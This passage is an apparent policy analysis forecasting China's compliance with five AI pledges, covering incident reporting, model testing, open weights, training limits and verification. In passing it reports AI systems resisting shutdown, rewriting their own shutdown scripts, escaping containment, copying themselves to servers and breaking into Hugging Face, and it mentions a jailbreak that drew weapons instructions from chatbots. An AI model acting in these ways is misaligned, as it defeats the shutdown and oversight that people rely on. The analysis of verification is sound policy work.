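The trend in computing power depends heavily on American policy. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centers. It also required licences for chip exports to five more countries and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if Washington enforces strict controls, the United States would have 12 times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027, instead of 6 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending on how many chips China makes itself. If Washington instead sells China access through American cloud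 companies, the ratio would fall to between 3 and 5 by 2030. Rhodium Group expects something in between.

The chip rule makes secret training harder, which lowers China's gain from cheating on a pledge. But because the rule already restricts China's access to chips, it leaves Washington with less to threaten to withhold. American tariffs had the same effect before China restricted rare earths.

### Where the six explanations point

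The table applies the same simple rules as the comparison of eight past commitments.

| Pledge | Core interest | Outside judge | Power shift | Cost abroad | Politics at home | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Break | Break | Keep | Break | Keep | Keep |
| Incident notice | Break | Break | Keep | Break | Break | Break |
| Testing | Keep | Break | Keep | Break | Keep | Keep |
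| Withholding weights | Keep | Break | Keep | Keep | Unclear | Keep |
| Training limit | Break | Break | Break | Break | Break | Keep |

The explanation based on outside judges predicts that China would break all five pledges, because none of them has one. The other explanations distinguish between the pledges. Under those, a pledge to notify the other side of incidents looks more likely to be broken than a pledge to withhold model weights, although China would give up much less by keeping it.

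### Human control of nuclear launch

China made this pledge in 2024 and would very probably keep it (about 95 per cent). Three explanations point to a breach: nuclear command is a matter of national security, nobody can rule on a violation, and nobody outside China would see one. But they matter only if Beijing wants to let a computer decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It has little reason to, because the Communist Party insists on commanding the army itself and would be giving up that command to software.

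The best argument against this forecast is that China might want a system that could retaliate without its leaders if it came to fear an attack that could kill them within minutes. The Soviet Union built such a system in the 1980s, called Perimeter, which kept a few officers in the chain of command. China could do something similar and say, correctly, that a human still made the decision. An early sign would be Chinese military writing or an equipment order describing a system that gives the officer only seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

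### Notice of serious incidents

Suppose an AI agent at a Chinese company breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to rented servers. The Chinese government can't tell the United States until the company reports the incident, and the company may prefer to clean up quietly. City officials who have supported the company may prefer that too. In early 2003, officials understated the number of SARS cases in Beijing's hospitals for weeks, and the health minister lost his job that April. Accidents are embarrassing at every level, so this pledge depends on many people reporting their own failures.

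Even if the news reached the leadership, officials would have reasons to keep it secret. The model might belong to an army contractor, or the accident might undermine the party's claim that it keeps people safe. If the incident stayed inside China, officials could stay silent with little risk of being caught.

China would probably receive more warnings than it gave, because American companies have the most capable models and many of the early accidents should therefore happen in the United States. If China didn't report its own accidents, Washington could stop reporting in return, and China would lose those warnings. Reports could also be confidential, which would make them less embarrassing.

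Beijing would most likely report only the incidents that foreigners would discover anyway. The chance of full compliance is perhaps 35 per cent. Other governments could suspect a breach if they learned of a serious Chinese incident from a security company or a leak before Beijing reported it through the official channel. A year without reports would also be suspicious, but less so, because there may have been no incidents to report.

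### Testing before release

Chinese companies already have to test chatbots before offering them to the public, so Beijing has officials and paperwork for reviewing them and can block their release. It would need to add tests for the dangers that foreigners worry about most. Existing tests concentrate on political content and have missed other dangers. In late 2025 the China Media Project used a simple, well-known trick to get DeepSeek and Alibaba models to give accurate instructions for making anthrax and explosives.

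China also lacks a government institute that does this work. The China AI Safety and Development Association describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of testing models itself. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, do test models, though the quality of these tests is sometimes unclear.

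Companies have begun to set their own testing policies. On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a policy for assessing its models in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). This makes a testing pledge shallower, at least for DeepSeek, because the company now says it will test anyway, though the policy is too new to have a compliance record.

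Beijing has few leading developers to watch, but local governments could still hinder enforcement. According to Lawfare, Chinese cities compete to reward AI development, for instance with vouchers for computing power. An official who has paid for a model's training has little reason to want it to fail a safety test.

The chance that companies would do real tests for the named dangers is about 55 per cent. The most likely failure is paper compliance, where every company files a report and no model ever fails. Competition is the reason to make a lower estimate. Singer and colleagues judge that promoting innovation remains the leadership's immediate priority, and regulators may not dare to delay a national champion's model when an American rival is about to release a better one.

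Independent testers would probably find the first sign of a breach. In November 2026 the Chinese safety firm Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 per cent of tests without the company's filters, and in 12 per cent with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). If a company's official report had said its model never resisted shutdown, a result like this would show that the report was wrong.

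### Withholding dangerous weights

This pledge would cut into a policy that has served China well. Cheung and Wang give several reasons why Beijing supports open weights:

- Developers around the world improve the models, which partly makes up for China's shortage of chips.
- Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to models whose weights they have.
- Free models win goodwill in developing countries. Users have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models.
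- Banks, ministries and the army can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off.

The last reason does not require companies to publish the weights, since Beijing could order them to give the weights only to Chinese users. Not every company depends on openness, either. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba has held back one of its strongest models.

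#### The draft export rules

Beijing is building the legal means to stop a release. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that in July 2026 officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the best models. On 16 October the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports, according to MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Exporters had to start registering at once, before the list was final.

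The draft would ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). But a company that publishes a restricted technology openly would get an automatic licence. In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a ministry spokesperson said that approval would be more or less immediate. The spokesperson said the list's aims include keeping AI under human control and encouraging open source.

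So the draft gives Beijing the power to block AI exports, but does not block them now. The Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets it as a signal that Beijing could stop the flow if it wanted to. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies were cleared within ten days. Because the temporary rules require only registration, such quick clearance is expected and need not indicate lax enforcement.

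#### Who decides which models are dangerous?

DeepSeek's new policy shows how much a model's release can depend on the threshold. The company compares each model with others in the four risk areas. It can release a model that is weaker than the strongest one already available for download. A stronger model needs more analysis and approval. If a model reaches the world frontier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without evidence that the model is safely below the company's "red lines".

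A relative threshold places little burden on a company while it trails American companies, because its models rarely reach the top tier. The threshold also rises each time a company publishes a somewhat stronger model, because that model becomes the standard for the next one. A pledge written this way could permit a long series of small steps to a model that nobody would have approved at the start.

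#### The forecast

The pledge to withhold weights is the easiest of the five to police. Anyone can see that a company has published a model, download it and test it. Few companies are involved, and Beijing can stop any of them. A shift in power might make China more likely to keep this pledge, since once it had caught up, it would have more to lose by giving its best models away.

On the other hand, a single violation would defeat the pledge's purpose, because nobody can recall weights after publication. The burden would also fall more heavily on Beijing, since American companies sell mostly closed models. Beijing could also argue that openness protects people. Roytburg reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's chief executive told the UN Security Council that closed American models had refused to help with its defence and that it had used an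 open Chinese model.

The odds of compliance are about 60 per cent. The China Media Project disagrees, saying that Xi's promise to deepen cooperation on open source makes a U-turn impossible. That looks too strong now that ministries have drafted rules that could lead to one, but it is a fair warning that Beijing will not act early. Graham Webster thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, since the authorities already watch the domestic internet closely.

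A breach would be obvious if a company published a model that had failed an agreed test. It would be harder to spot if officials narrowed the definition of "dangerous" shortly before a popular model was due for release.

### A limit on training

The final pledge is the only one that could decide which country leads in AI. At first it might not hold China back. If the limit were set at today's American level, Chinese companies would take some months to reach it, while American companies could not advance. China could therefore sign gladly and comply easily for a while, but that would be weak evidence of what it would do once it reached the limit.

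#### The pull of a decisive lead

Researchers disagree about what happens once AI can build better AI without human help. According to Rhodium Group, some expect the front-runner to pull decisively ahead, while others expect gradual progress. Governments usually keep promises because they fear their partners will stop cooperating after a breach. If the first group is right, that reason weakens, because a country with a decisive lead would no longer need the cooperation.

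In an invented example, a decisive lead is worth 200. A country that cheats without winning that lead loses future cooperation worth 40, as in the earlier model. It loses 500 if there is an AI disaster.

| Situation | Expected gain from cheating | Expected loss of cooperation | Expected cost of added disaster risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of a decisive lead | 20 | 36 | 0 | Kept |
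| 30% chance of a decisive lead | 60 | 28 | 0 | Broken |
| The same, but cheating adds 10 points to the risk of disaster | 60 | 28 | 50 | Kept |
| The same, but the rival is already cheating, so joining in adds only 2 points | 60 | 0 | 10 | Broken |

Fear of losing control of AI can therefore keep the pledge from failing, because the winner of the race would suffer from the disaster too. But both governments have to share the fear. A government that expects its rival to race anyway will think that the danger is coming whatever it does, and that it might as well win.

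There is some evidence of such fear in Beijing. China's AI standards committee wrote in September 2026 that AI was trending towards improving itself, and discussed reports of models that resisted shutdown or escaped containment. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects this and similar statements. MIRI is an American institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to choose hopeful examples. None of these statements commits China to slow down.

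Past scares have changed policy quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Cuban missile crisis as a threat that pushed rivals into deep cooperation, but adds that states might cooperate only if they can check on each other. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* points to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, whose members accepted intrusive inspections because they feared nuclear war. China fits this example poorly because, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, it has to open only the civilian sites it offers for inspection.

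#### Why the pledge would get harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a joint pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower initially gets about 81 per cent of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. As it catches up, it has fewer of those methods left to learn, so it would need 12 months of secret work to reach a leader that had stopped. That gives the leader 12 months to notice and respond.

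During the pause, both countries keep installing chips and their computing power doubles every six months, so a secret program would run faster the later it began. One that began two years into the pause would need only 5.7 months to catch up. A shorter warning time requires closer monitoring, and eventually the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the pause could not start.

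Gan chose the inputs to illustrate a scenario, so the exact months mean little. The mechanism is more convincing, and it makes a long pause, such as the five-year plan Gan examines, look doubtful. In the model, a closer race is also harder to stop. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months to catch up from the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

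#### Hidden data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals for enforcing limits on AI through its hardware in *How to Catch a GPU*. They think inspectors could control the data centers they know about, and could track new chips because so few factories make them. The weak point is finding existing chips that a government has hidden. Satellites can reliably spot data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller ones are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

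Researchers have attributed 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to China without tracing which companies own them. If they were all H100s, they could fill more than 100 sites, each just small enough to escape notice. There is no evidence that anyone is hiding chips this way, and linking so many sites for one training run would be difficult, but nobody could rule it out when a pledge took effect.

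The odds that China would comply for five years are about 20 per cent, and they would be higher for a single year. The main argument for more optimism is that China has less computing power, so it has a poor chance of winning a secret race and much to gain from stopping the leader. That argument weakens as China catches up. Early signs of a breach would include large power connections or chip purchases with no declared use, and well-known researchers who stopped publishing. Each can have an innocent explanation, so several signs together would be stronger evidence than any one alone.

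### The forecasts side by side

| Pledge | Odds of compliance | Likeliest failure | Strongest opposing reading | First sign of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | 95% | Reinterpretation | Fear of a sudden attack leads China to automate retaliation | Officers have only seconds to approve a machine's advice |
| Incident notice | 35% | Silence about domestic incidents | China values American warnings enough to report fully | News of an incident comes from a leak |
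| Testing | 55% | Paper compliance | Regulators will not delay a national champion | Outsiders quickly find dangers that official tests missed |
| Withholding weights | 60% | A narrow definition of "dangerous" | Open source matters too much to China's strategy | A model that failed a test appears online |
| Training limit | 20% | Secret training | China gains most from freezing the race | Power and chips with no declared use |

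### How design changes the forecast

Negotiators cannot change China's core interests, but they can change what a pledge requires and how easily others can check it. The table shows how much a better design might help the four weaker pledges, though these odds are even rougher than the earlier ones.

| Pledge | Better design | Odds before | Odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | A list of incidents to report within 72 hours, in confidence | 35% | 55% |
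| Testing | Named dangers, with each side free to repeat the tests | 55% | 70% |
| Withholding weights | A fixed danger test, enforced through Chinese export licences | 60% | 75% |
| Training limit | One-year terms, declared chips and inspections | 20% | 35% |

#### Precise terms

Vague wording would do the most damage to the promises on incidents and testing. The text could define an incident as any case in which a model ran outside its developer's control or broke into someone else's computers. It should define "release" to include supply to business customers and the army. If Beijing would not accept that, it is better to exclude the army explicitly than to leave the question for later.

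A training limit is harder to define precisely. Most proposals cap the amount of computation in a training run, because inspectors can measure it. But companies keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit becomes too loose over time. They can also train a model in parts that each stay below the limit. Negotiators would have to revise the limit regularly, and each revision would give either side a chance to leave.

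#### Detection without a foreign judge

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical tools for checking compliance do not exist yet, but argue that physical inspections can often replace them. Inspections would ease the technical problem but make agreement harder to reach, because they are what Beijing is most likely to refuse.

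*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty that tries to get round this by having China and the United States each run their own verification. Each would also promise not to interfere with the other's remote sensing, including satellites, a rule borrowed from Cold War arms treaties. China could accept this arrangement more easily than a ruling by foreigners. But, as with the Phase One trade deal, no neutral body would decide whether either side had complied. A joint technical panel that published measurements without judging compliance might be a workable compromise.

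#### Fitting Chinese rules

A pledge is easier to keep when Chinese officials already do something like it. To keep a pledge on dangerous weights, Beijing would need to change one line of its draft export rules, so that a model that failed a danger test no longer got an automatic licence. The idea has support in China. At a discussion held by the Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the law professor Chen Bing proposed reviewing the most advanced open technology before export and keeping the most sensitive at home. Cheung and Wang report that by July a commentary account run by state television was explaining similar ideas to the public.

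Such a rule would be Chinese law with a Chinese purpose, so nationalists would have little to object to. It would not prevent paper compliance, but teams sent from the capital would help reduce it, as they did with air pollution, because they would depend less on the cities that had invested in the models. Foreign testers could check the results once a model's weights were public, but by then it would be too late to withdraw them.

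#### Reciprocal steps and American conduct

Governments can test each other with small exchanges before much is at stake. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they begin by telling each other where their major data centers are and what their unreleased models can do. Each could check the other's list of data centers against its own satellite images. Honest answers would make a pledge to limit training more believable, and a lie discovered at this stage would do much less harm than one discovered during a pause.

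Gan finds that cooperation on a training limit lasts longer if both countries do safety research during the pause and can verify it. In the main example, it lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9, because the research makes the pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. Slower growth in the number of chips should also help, because that growth shortens the warning time. Washington could also offer a yearly quota of chips for declared data centers and stop it if China cheated. The quota would give China a continuing reason to comply, but it would also add to the computing power available for a breach.

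None of this works unless the United States does its part. In the example of the decisive lead, China cheats once it believes its rival is cheating, even though it would lose more in a disaster than it could gain. According to Roytburg, President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. American supporters of a slowdown create a different problem. They argue, as Rhodium Group describes it, that the United States can safely slow down only if chip controls slow China too. Beijing may see that more as a plan to keep China behind than as shared restraint.

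*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how Washington could make believable promises about its own use of powerful AI, and concludes that some methods depend on unsolved technical problems. The United States could also take simpler steps, such as reporting its own incidents first, opening an American data center to Chinese inspectors on the same terms it asks of China, and writing its promises into law so that a new president could not drop them overnight. If it did these things and China still refused to reciprocate, the refusal would be much better evidence about China's intentions than any earlier forecast.
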